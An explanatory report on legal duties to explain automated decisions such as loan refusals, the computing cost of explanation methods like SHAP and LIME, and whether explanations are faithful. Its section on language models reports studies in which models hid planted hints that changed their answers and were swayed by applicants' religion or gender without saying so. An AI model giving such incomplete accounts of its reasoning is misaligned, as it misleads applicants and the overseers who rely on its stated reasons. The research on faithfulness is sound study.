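American credit law has required reasons for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, normally require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of her right to request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes in it, such as a stranger's late payment listed under her name.

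These duties come from the statute and Regulation B, so they remained in force when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The official interpretations published with the regulation also remained in place. They allow a lender to choose reasons from a credit score by comparing the applicant's points for each feature with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The features on which she falls furthest below that average become the principal reasons.

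The choice of comparison group can change the result. Suppose applicants who only just pass have an average income of 34, debts of 9 and one late payment, while all applicants have an average income of 42, debts of 8 and one late payment.

| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her gap | Average of all applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | 34 | +2 | 42 | −6 |
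| Debt | −10 | −9 | −1 | −8 | −2 |
| Late payments | −10 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | −4 | 29 | −13 |

Her main problem is late payments under the first method, and her income isn't a problem at all. Income is her main problem under the second method. Both lists accurately reflect her score, and the interpretations permit both, but an applicant who received the second list might never look at her payment record.

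The notice can also give very little detail. A lender must name the factors it scored, but need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. The law thus sacrifices detail to give everyone some reason. Software can work out which factors to name for every applicant at almost no cost, which helps explain how the duty has survived in an industry that makes millions of decisions.

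California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for a wider range of decisions, including employment, housing, education and healthcare. From January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making must notify people beforehand. On request, they must explain the logic that produced the person's result and how they used the result. A business must also let people opt out of the automated decision unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn it. The loan applicant might gain little, because California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

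Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required the principal reasons for each adverse decision, a chance to correct the data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. Before it took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027.

### More permissive rules in the UK and Australia

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Mills & Reeve explain, a business can now rely on its legitimate interests to make such decisions, whereas EU law would require a contract, legal authority or consent. The business must provide information about these decisions and a way to contest them, including human review. The ICO's guidance on explanations, which distinguishes outcomes from processes, is good-practice advice, not a binding code.

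From 10 December 2026, Australia requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use in significant decisions. They must also list the kinds of decisions that the programs make alone and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*. A refused loan applicant could learn from the policy that the bank uses payment histories to automate lending decisions, but not what her own history contained or how it affected her result.

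The duty is broad, though shallow. It covers programs that are a key factor in a human's decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final choice (Holding Redlich, *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare*, 2026). The regulator's guidance even applies the duty to employers who let managers use an AI chat tool to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions (Piper Alderman, *When The Machine Decides*, 2026). But the duty does not require organisations to disclose commercially confidential information about the systems (IDM, *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making*, 2026).

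### Does high volume limit the duty?

Most of these laws make some allowances for decision-makers, but not for having thousands of refusals to explain.

| Law | Do reasons come automatically? | Allowances for cost or volume |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | General information does; reasons for one decision come on request | Refusal or a fee for manifestly unfounded or excessive requests; extra time for complex or numerous ones |
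| AI Act, Article 86 | No, on request | None in the article |
| EU platform work directive | Yes, for restricted, suspended or closed accounts | None for a high number of decisions |
| UK data protection law | Information about the decision does; fuller information comes on request | Like the GDPR, and the organisation need only make a reasonable and proportionate search |
| US credit law | Yes, or on request after a notice of the right | Lenders with no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give notice orally |
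| California's rules | A general notice does; the logic and outcome come on request | Businesses below certain size thresholds are exempt |
| Australian privacy law | General information only | Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt |

The allowances in American, Californian and Australian law favour small organisations. A lender with 100 applications a year may give its reasons over the telephone, while one with 100,000 must give them in writing, though each letter costs it less than it would cost a small lender. The GDPR lets an organisation that receives many requests take up to three months to answer them instead of one, but it must still answer them.

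The EU's Digital Services Act makes a clear exception for volume. It requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, unless the material is deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam. The exception depends on what the sender did, so a platform that removes millions of ordinary posts must still give a statement for each one. It also may not leave complaints about those removals entirely to software.

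Laws that require reasons only on request also limit the work of explaining decisions, though less visibly, because many people never ask. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports a survey for the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Awareness of the right to an explanation could well be similar. If everyone knew about these rights and used them, a bank that now answers a few letters by hand would, like an American lender, have to give reasons for every refusal.

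The deadlines for explaining decisions are also far longer than the time taken to make them. A bank may refuse a mortgage in a second and lawfully take a month to say why. Under the Digital Services Act, however, a platform must give its statement of reasons by the day the restriction begins. A platform that removes posts within seconds can only comply if software writes the reasons too.

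## Can explanations be produced as fast as the decisions?

If a bank refuses 100,000 applicants a day, a single machine running day and night would have about 0.86 seconds to explain each refusal. Software can explain some models' decisions thousands of times faster than that, but it needs minutes per case for others.

LIME, Shapley values, Anchors and counterfactual search are four of the best-known explanation methods, and all can explain a black-box model by altering its inputs, running it again and recording how the output changes. The time they take therefore depends mainly on how many runs they need and how long each run takes.

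### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near one person's case. The software makes many altered copies of the loan applicant's record, for example with an income of 33 or with three late payments, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a linear formula, a weighted sum like the bank's, that comes as close as possible to the model's results. Copies that resemble the applicant count for more. In symbols, LIME chooses the linear formula g that minimises

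Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and π(z) is a weight that grows with z's similarity to the applicant. LIME also limits g to a few features so that a person can read the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes the features with large coefficients in g as the important ones.

The bank's formula is linear, so LIME would recover its weights of +1 for each €1,000 of income, −1 for each €1,000 of debt and −5 for each late payment. When the model is a black box, g only approximates it, and another random batch of copies may give a somewhat different g.

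### Shapley values

LIME's −5 is the effect of one more late payment. A Shapley value is instead one feature's share of the whole gap between the applicant's score and a comparison score. The idea comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing the winnings of a game fairly among the players. SHAP, the best-known version for explaining models, treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

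The comparison is an average applicant with an income of 34, a debt of 8 and no late payments, who scores 26. (These are new figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.) The attributions come from replacing the average values with the loan applicant's own, one at a time, and recording how much each replacement changes the score. Her income of 36 raises it by 2 to 28, her debt of 10 lowers it by 2 to 26, and her two late payments lower it by 10 to 16. The attributions add up to −10, the gap between her score and the average applicant's.

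The order of the replacements makes no difference here because each feature adds or removes the same number of points whatever the others are, but it matters when features interact. Suppose the bank deducts another six points from anyone who has both a debt of 10 or more and a late payment, so that she scores 10. If her debt goes in before her late payments, the late payments trigger the extra deduction and account for −16. If the late payments go in first, they account for only −10, and the debt accounts for −8 instead of −2. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines a feature's Shapley value as the average of its contributions over all possible orders. That gives −13 for late payments, −5 for debt and +2 for income, which add up to the new gap of −16.

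Many orders share the same intermediate steps, so the usual formula groups them by sets of features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the comparison values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

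Three features form eight sets, counting the empty one. Each additional feature doubles the number, so 20 features form about a million sets and 30 form about a billion. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, an exact explanation takes about 17 minutes with 20 features and about 12 days with 30.

The choice of comparison can multiply this computation. Analysts often compare an applicant with the records of many real people, rather than with a single average applicant, and average the results, a method called background SHAP. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, consider it the most accurate of the three common ways to fill in missing features. But with 100 people in the comparison, a black box has to run 100 times for every set of features.

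### Sampling instead of counting

Most software for black boxes therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee found an efficient way to do this in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the software chooses the weights correctly, and called the resulting method KernelSHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives the weight of a set of k features, up to a constant factor, as

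(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of different sets of that size. With 20 features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.05, while a set of ten has a weight of about one millionth. Very small and very large sets provide most of the information, so the software can concentrate on them and ignore most of the million.

Sampling still needs many runs of the model for each person. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) counted how many runs different methods needed to reach a given accuracy on census, bankruptcy and online news data. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 per case, and the best sampling method they tried needed 200 to 500. At a millisecond per run, that is 0.2 to 2 seconds per case, close to the bank's limit of 0.86 seconds.

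The price of a run can matter more than its duration. Suppose an outside company hosts the model and charges the bank one cent per run. An explanation that needs 2,000 runs would cost €20, as much as half an hour of the caseworker's time in the earlier example.

### Anchors and counterfactual search

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, explains a decision with a rule. It looks for a few facts about the applicant that almost guarantee the refusal whatever her other features are. A rule A qualifies if

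P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ 0.95

where x is the applicant's record, f now gives the decision rather than the score, and z is a randomly altered record. The user can choose a threshold other than 95 per cent. Among the rules that qualify, the method prefers one that applies to many people.

For the original loan formula, the rule "income below 40, debt of at least 10 and at least two late payments" guarantees a refusal, because the score must be below 40 − 10 − 10 = 20. If few people with such debts and late payments earn enough to pass, the software may drop income from the rule. The shorter rule would cover more people, but the applicant would not learn from it that a higher income would also have got her the loan. The search must test each candidate rule on many altered records, so it too can take thousands of runs.

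A counterfactual search, as Huang and Grote describe it, looks for an altered input that changes the output while staying as similar as possible to the original. For the bank, that means finding the record x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 20

where f is the score again and d measures how different two records are. One late payment fewer would give the applicant 21, and an income of 40 or a debt of 6 exactly 20. The measure d determines which of these changes she hears about. If it counts one late payment as equal to €1,000, the late payment is the smallest change. If the bank tells the software that nobody can change their payment history, the answer will be income or debt. Huang and Grote note that people dispute whether a sensible measure of similarity exists at all.

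The search takes little computation when a small change is enough. With 100 features and ten alternative values for each, the software can test every change to a single feature in 1,000 runs, and it can stop early if it finds a good one. Testing every change to two features would take another 495,000 runs. Proving that no smaller change exists can therefore be slow, but an applicant may not need that proof.

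### Tree models

For many of the models that banks and insurers use, software can avoid most of this work by using the model's internal structure. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant's debt is above 9, and each route through them ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the numbers from many trees, often hundreds. Each leaf contributes to the total separately, and only the features tested on the route to that leaf affect its contribution.

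TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, uses this structure to compute Shapley values without listing the sets. It works through each route and keeps track of what proportion of all feature sets would lead down each branch. When a set leaves out the feature in a question, TreeSHAP follows both answers and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. The computing time grows in proportion to

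T × L × D²

for T trees with at most L leaves each and a depth of D questions. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that comes to 230,400 basic steps. The number of features does not appear in the formula, whereas 50 features would form about a million billion sets.

In *GPUTreeShap*, Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) adapted the method for graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. They compared one Nvidia V100 GPU with 40 ordinary processor cores. The times below are for explaining 10,000 cases with models trained on US census data.

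| Trees | Depth | 40 processor cores | One GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| 100 | 8 | 1.14 s | 0.08 s |
| 1,000 | 16 | 88.12 s | 4.67 s |

Even the slowest result is about nine milliseconds per person. Eight GPUs produced 1.2 million explanations a second for a medium-sized model of Californian house prices. But a GPU takes time to start each job, so the ordinary processor was faster for fewer than about 180 cases. A bank that answers applicants one at a time on its website would gain little from a GPU, but it could use one to explain the whole day's refusals overnight.

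Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) made these calculations faster still in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* by rewriting the sum over feature sets as an integral. They found that evaluating it at eight fixed points gave all the precision a computer could use. For a census model with 1,000 trees, the time needed to explain its predictions for 1,000 people on an ordinary processor fell from 7.8 seconds to 1.3. Across 12 models, the speedup ranged from almost none to more than tenfold. They merged the processor version into XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree ensembles, so its users will get the faster method without changing their code.

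Wettenstein and colleagues also timed explanations of how pairs of features act together. Such an explanation could show the applicant that the combination of debt and late payments added the extra six points, which ordinary Shapley values split between the two features. For the same large census model, the time per person fell from 325 milliseconds to 24.

The largest speed-up is for background SHAP. Nadel and Wettenstein explained about three million records of computer network traffic, using nearly five million others for comparison. They estimated that the 2020 algorithm would have taken eight years. A 2023 method took 44 minutes, and theirs took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a GPU. The practical gain is smaller than the eight-year estimate implies, because the standard SHAP software uses at most 100 records for comparison. If running time shrinks in proportion,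 that software would need about an hour and a half.

Very deep trees are the exception. In *QuadraSHAP* (2026), TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case on text-classification ensembles up to 100 questions deep. The paper's new method was 15 to 30 times faster. For background SHAP, *WOODELF-HD* (2026) reports a 162-fold speed-up at a depth of 15, but the standard software was faster from a depth of 21. Mitchell and colleagues observe that accurate tree ensembles are almost never deeper than 16, so few lenders are likely to have this problem.

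### Neural networks

A neural network has no separate routes to exploit, because every input can affect every later step. Nadel and Wettenstein cite earlier proofs that computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. No known method for that stays fast as the puzzles grow. The result applies to exact answers in the worst case. For a network with ten inputs, there are only 1,024 sets of inputs to evaluate, and sampling can give an approximate answer for a larger network.

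FastSHAP, the method of Jethani and colleagues, does most of the computation before any applicant asks for an explanation. It trains a second neural network, the explainer, to predict the Shapley values. Calculating correct values for training would take too much computation, so the training software repeatedly picks a case and a set of features, compares the explainer's attributions with the output for that set, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the error. After training, the explainer needs one run per case.

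Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and KernelSHAP on two image collections, using eight processor cores and one V100 GPU. KernelSHAP took about 27 seconds per image on the first collection and 65 seconds on the second, while FastSHAP took about 2.4 milliseconds on both. Training FastSHAP took 11.6 hours for the first collection and 2.4 hours for the second. On the first collection, FastSHAP saved about 27 seconds per image, so it made up for its training time after about 1,500 images.

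A bank with 100,000 refusals a day would pass that point within the first half-hour. But it would have to train a new explainer whenever it replaced its model. The applicant would also receive one network's prediction about another, which adds a possible source of error. For images, Jethani and colleagues could not compare the results with correct Shapley values, because those would have taken too long to compute.

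### Models that people can read

A bank can avoid all these calculations by using a model as simple as the loan formula. For a weighted sum, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average:

- income: 1 × (36 − 34) = +2
- debt: −1 × (10 − 8) = −2
- late payments: −5 × (2 − 0) = −10

Counterfactuals are just as easy to compute. The applicant is four points short, so dividing four by a feature's weight shows how far that feature would have to change. A small decision tree is also easy to explain, since the questions on the applicant's path to the leaf already form the kind of rule that Anchors has to search for.

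Even a simple model can be hard to understand. A weighted sum of 300 features is quick to compute but too long for people to read. A short formula may predict repayment less accurately than an ensemble, and a wrong prediction can harm an applicant more than a slow explanation. The loss in accuracy depends on the bank's data, and the bank can measure it by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors.

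### Explaining only on request

A decision-maker can also wait to explain a decision until someone asks. Suppose each explanation takes 27 seconds, as KernelSHAP did on the first collection of images. Explaining a day's 100,000 refusals would take one machine 31 days, so the bank would need more than 31 machines to keep up. If only one in 100 refused applicants asked, one machine could finish the day's requests in seven and a half hours. The GDPR allows a month for the answer, so even a much slower method would be fast enough.

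This only works if the bank can recreate the decision, for which it has to store:

- the applicant's features exactly as the model received them
- the version of the model, along with the software that prepared its inputs
- the threshold and any other rules the bank applied to the score
- the score, the decision and the time
- the comparison records and settings that the explanation method uses.

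The bank can easily get the first item wrong by storing only a link to the applicant's credit file, which may have changed by the time she asks. Storing the data itself takes little space. A record of 300 numbers at eight bytes each takes up 2.4 kilobytes, so ten million decisions would fit into 24 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The bank needs to save the model only once per version.

Without the old model, the bank can't explain the old decision. Suppose the bank has since reduced the deduction for a late payment from five points to three. The new model gives the applicant 36 − 10 − 6 = 20, which is enough for approval, so explaining its result wouldn't explain her refusal. She could still spot a stranger's late payment on her record in the stored features. But nobody could work out how much that payment had counted against her, or whether she would have got the loan without it.

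The bank could try to train a second model to imitate the old model's stored decisions. Wettenstein and colleagues mention that analysts already imitate complicated models with tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP can explain the ensembles quickly. But the explanation would describe the second model, which might have treated this applicant differently. If an outside company runs the bank's model, the contract should therefore guarantee the bank continued access to old versions.

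The bank can also compute the explanation when it makes the decision and store it with the record. This takes a few milliseconds for a tree ensemble and protects the applicant if the model is later unavailable. But the stored explanation covers only the questions the bank anticipated, so an applicant who wants to know what the decision would have been with a different employment date still needs the old model.

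### Language models

A language model can give a reason for its decision in the same reply. It has to run its network once for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The word "refuse" takes one or two tokens, and a short paragraph of reasons takes perhaps 150. At an assumed 100 tokens a second and €10 per million tokens, the paragraph would add 1.5 seconds and 0.15 cents to each refusal, whether or not the reasons were true. For 100,000 refusals a day, that would be €150. The provider can process many applications in parallel, so the extra time need not cause a queue.

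Testing what actually affected the decision takes far more computing. If an application contains 1,000 words and each word counts as a feature, the number of possible sets of words has 302 digits. Even a sample of 2,000 runs, at half a second each, would take about 17 minutes if done one after another.

Grouping the words into ten passages leaves only 1,024 sets to evaluate, which would take about eight and a half minutes. The applicant would learn which passage mattered but not which words in it. Jethani and colleagues similarly divided each image into a grid of 196 squares instead of explaining every pixel.

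A simpler test is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the decision changes. For ten passages, that takes ten extra runs, or five seconds. It could show, for example, whether the model would still have refused the applicant if she had not mentioned her stay in hospital. It could miss two passages that would each have been enough for a refusal, because removing either one alone would not change the decision.

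### Where computing time is an obstacle

Computing time is not a good reason for a bank to withhold explanations of decisions made by a formula or an ordinary tree ensemble. For the largest census model in the table, the older version of TreeSHAP could explain 100,000 refusals in about 15 minutes on 40 processor cores. Small neural networks that use a few dozen recorded facts are also manageable, because each run is fast and the software can sample.

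Speed is a real obstacle for large neural networks and language models if every affected person must receive tested attributions at the moment of the decision. A fast explainer such as FastSHAP may remove this obstacle for some of these networks, but Jethani and colleagues tested it on tables and images, not on language models. Even when the model is fast, an outside provider's charge for each run can be an obstacle. Explaining decisions only on request makes most of these cases practical, but it does not satisfy laws that require reasons for every decision. Decision-makers subject to such a law can estimate how much time and money explanations will take before they choose a model, so they are responsible for the delay if they choose one that is slow to explain.

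## Do the explanations describe what the system did?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the system did. Even an explanation produced in milliseconds can be unfaithful. For example, the bank might tell the applicant that it refused her because of her debt, when the system rejected her because of her late payments. That explanation can sound reasonable, so she cannot detect the mistake by reading it.

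### How researchers test explanations

Researchers usually test an attribution by changing the features it ranks highest and running the model again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several tests of faithfulness and notes that they are not equivalent. One removes the top features and measures how far the output falls. Another keeps only the top features and measures how much of the output remains. A third checks that the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the comparison score.

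The third test can miss obvious mistakes. For the original loan formula, the attributions were +2 for income, −2 for debt and −10 for late payments. If faulty software swapped the last two, the numbers would still add up to −10. The first test would catch the swap, because giving the applicant an average debt raises her score by two points, not ten. But removing a feature means replacing it with another value, which can create a record unlike any real applicant's, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of mortgage payments. The model's output for that record may be a poor guide to how it treats real people.

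Comparing each attribution with the correct one would be better, but often no correct one exists. For example, Shapley values split the six-point deduction for combining debt with late payments equally between the two features, but nothing in the loan formula requires this. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that for complicated models there is generally no single true answer to how much each feature contributed, even for an expert who can inspect everything. Counterfactual explanations are easier to check. Running the model once shows whether "With one late payment, you would have got the loan" is true.

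Some researchers make up for the missing answers by generating artificial data from a known formula. This works best when the formula gives each feature the same importance for everyone. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that a feature's contribution may vary from case to case, and that some earlier benchmarks supplied only its overall importance. In another controlled benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in all conditions. It warns that people who choose a method by reputation may get plausible but inaccurate explanations, which can harm those who use them to contest decisions.

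### Different methods, different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal in one explanation and count against the refusal in another.

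Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven features of each of 4,937 American defendants, along with the risk labels that a commercial system called COMPAS had given them. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about German loan applicants, whose records had 20 features. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

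Both explanations can be true even when they disagree, because the methods measure different things. Suppose the applicant's debt were 30 instead of 10. Compared with an average debt of 8, it would lower her score by 22 points, so a Shapley explanation would put debt first. LIME would put late payments first, because one more late payment lowers the score by five points and another €1,000 of debt lowers it by only one. Both explanations would be faithful to the formula, but an applicant who received only one would probably think it was complete.

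### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have helped, or whether her postcode affected the result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that many attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output for the person and its average output for the comparison group. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution.

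Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way near her record. If the model belongs to a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, any rule she follows satisfies

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and 1 − specificity is how often it raises a false alarm. Both are measured for the least favourable models. A coin toss makes the two rates equal, and someone using the rule has no guarantee of doing better.

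This happens because a Shapley value compares her with people whose records may be far from hers. Suppose two models both give her income of €36,000 an attribution of +2, compared with an average income of €34,000. In the first model, every further €1,000 adds a point. In the second, the points for income peak at €36,000 and then fall. A pay rise would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second, despite the identical attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that a model can still use a feature whose attribution is zero, so a zero for her postcode would not disprove her suspicion that it mattered.

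Experiments testing the theory used neural networks trained on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. On almost every task, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting how changing a feature would affect the output. LIME and other methods based only on the area around a record did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

Some attributions are still useful despite these results. For a linear model such as the original loan formula, all the methods recover the effect of a change exactly. The experiments used neural networks, and the problem could be milder in the tree ensembles common in lending. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on altered inputs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a noticeable effect more than 90 per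 cent of the time, without false alarms. At a millisecond per run, this would take about 20 seconds.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports another limit when features are closely correlated. For example, income and years in work may carry much the same information, so one accurate model may rely mainly on income and another on years in work. No single ranking of the two features can be faithful to both models. This matters less to someone contesting a past refusal, because only one model was used to make it. But if she applies again after the bank retrains its model, the bank could give her a different main reason for refusal even though nothing about her has changed.

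### Errors from fast approximations

Approximate methods can add their own errors. TreeSHAP mostly avoids these errors because it calculates Shapley values for tree ensembles without sampling. For other models, the error depends heavily on the number of features. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025), 200 samples reduced the relative error to about 0.005 with ten features, but the number of samples needed rose sharply as features were added. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) found that methods taking between 2.5 and 9 seconds to run were very accurate on census income data.

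The fastest explainers, which train a neural network to predict the attributions, make more mistakes. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five datasets, including credit and payment fraud, and compared the results with those of KernelSHAP, run with many samples, for eight versions of the Shapley value. In the best version, the fast explainer agreed with KernelSHAP on the most important feature in about 90 per cent of cases, so about one applicant in ten would have received a different main reason from the slower method. Some of these differences may be harmless, because two features can be almost tied for first place.

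Decisions based on text are harder to explain accurately. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared a fast explainer's scores with reference Shapley values. On a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.61 for customer reviews and 0.42 for a task that involves comparing sentences. The reference values were estimates too, because exact ones would have taken too much computation.

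A bank could at least find out how large the error is. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates a range guaranteed to contain each exact Shapley value for a neural network. If the range for late payments were −11 to −9 and the range for debt −3 to −1, the bank could be certain that the value for late payments was larger in magnitude. On the three datasets used for comparison, KernelSHAP ran out of memory before it could match this accuracy. The experiments allowed the new method up to ten minutes per calculation, so it may suit checking a sample of explanations better than explaining every refusal.

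### When the bank chooses the explanation

Most research on explanation methods assumes that everyone involved wants the truth, as engineers do when they look for a fault in their own model. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. They call a refused loan an adversarial context, because the bank knows the applicant may use its explanation against it. The bank can protect itself without lying by choosing among many defensible explanations.

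Bordt and colleagues point out that the explanation depends on choices the bank makes. The bank picks the model, the explanation method and its settings, and often the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a tree ensemble performed about equally well and made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but the explanations for the same person could be quite different. For a common type of black-box model trained on the German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, so a bank could truthfully give an applicant whichever one suited it.

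An explanation can also look convincing when the model has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to detect breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy and another on randomly shuffled answers, and the two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Researchers have shown that a decision-maker can deliberately make an explanation look innocent.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations added to black-box models are at best trivial in adversarial contexts and at worst harmful. They argue that an examiner who can run test cases through the system should ignore the explanations and test for discrimination directly. This is good advice for a regulator with staff and access to the system. The applicant has neither, so a true but selective explanation may be all she gets, but it can still help her. If a bank truthfully tells her that it counted two late payments against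 her, she has a reason to check whether both are hers.

The bank's freedom to choose an explanation also depends on the rules. A regulator could require the bank to choose one method, its settings and a comparison group in advance and use them for every applicant. The choice of method would still be somewhat arbitrary, as Bordt and colleagues would object, but the bank could no longer pick the safest explanation for each one.

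### The reasons language models give

The Dutch data protection authority does not accept a language model's stated reasons as an explanation of its decision, and several experiments support this caution. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into this reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on what they had written on some tasks and largely ignored it on others.

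In later tests, researchers planted a hint in the question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was right. If the hint changed the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic.

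Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. These figures depend partly on how the text is classified, as different methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An applicant would normally see only the final answer, so a bank that used such a model might need to keep the notes as well.

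Models trained to reason at length may be more likely to mention planted hints. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three such models described the hints much more reliably than ordinary models did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models more faithful, though not entirely so.

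Multiple-choice questions are very different from loan decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks, asking seven language models to decide on job, loan and university applications. Their software made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and looked for differences that changed the decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason.

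In a test on 2,500 artificial loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion rather than the majority one. When the change of religion altered the decision, only 12.4 per cent of the model's responses mentioned religion. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem in one application and an acceptable weakness in the other, though each explanation would have looked sensible to the applicant who received it.

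In the loan task, five of the seven models favoured women by about 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without mentioning it. Two favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Training a model to reason did not clearly help, since QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned influences on its loan decisions as a related model without that training.

The experiment is limited because the altered applications may have differed in unintended ways and developers have since released newer models. Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that an unmentioned influence is not necessarily unfair. But the applicant cannot run this test on her own refusal letter.

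A bank might instead use a tree ensemble to make the decision and a language model only to explain it. The language model could then give reasons that usually matter for a loan, even if the ensemble never used them. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a test for this, which removes the most important feature from a credit model and checks whether the language model's explanation still relies on it.

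### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black-box models with explanations attached. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation is wrong 10 per cent of the time, nobody can be sure which cases those are. She would use models simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules or a formula with few terms.

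Her argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual describes only one change for one applicant, so it can be exactly true without replacing the model. But it leaves out most of what the model does, whereas the applicant could use the loan formula to find every possible counterfactual herself.

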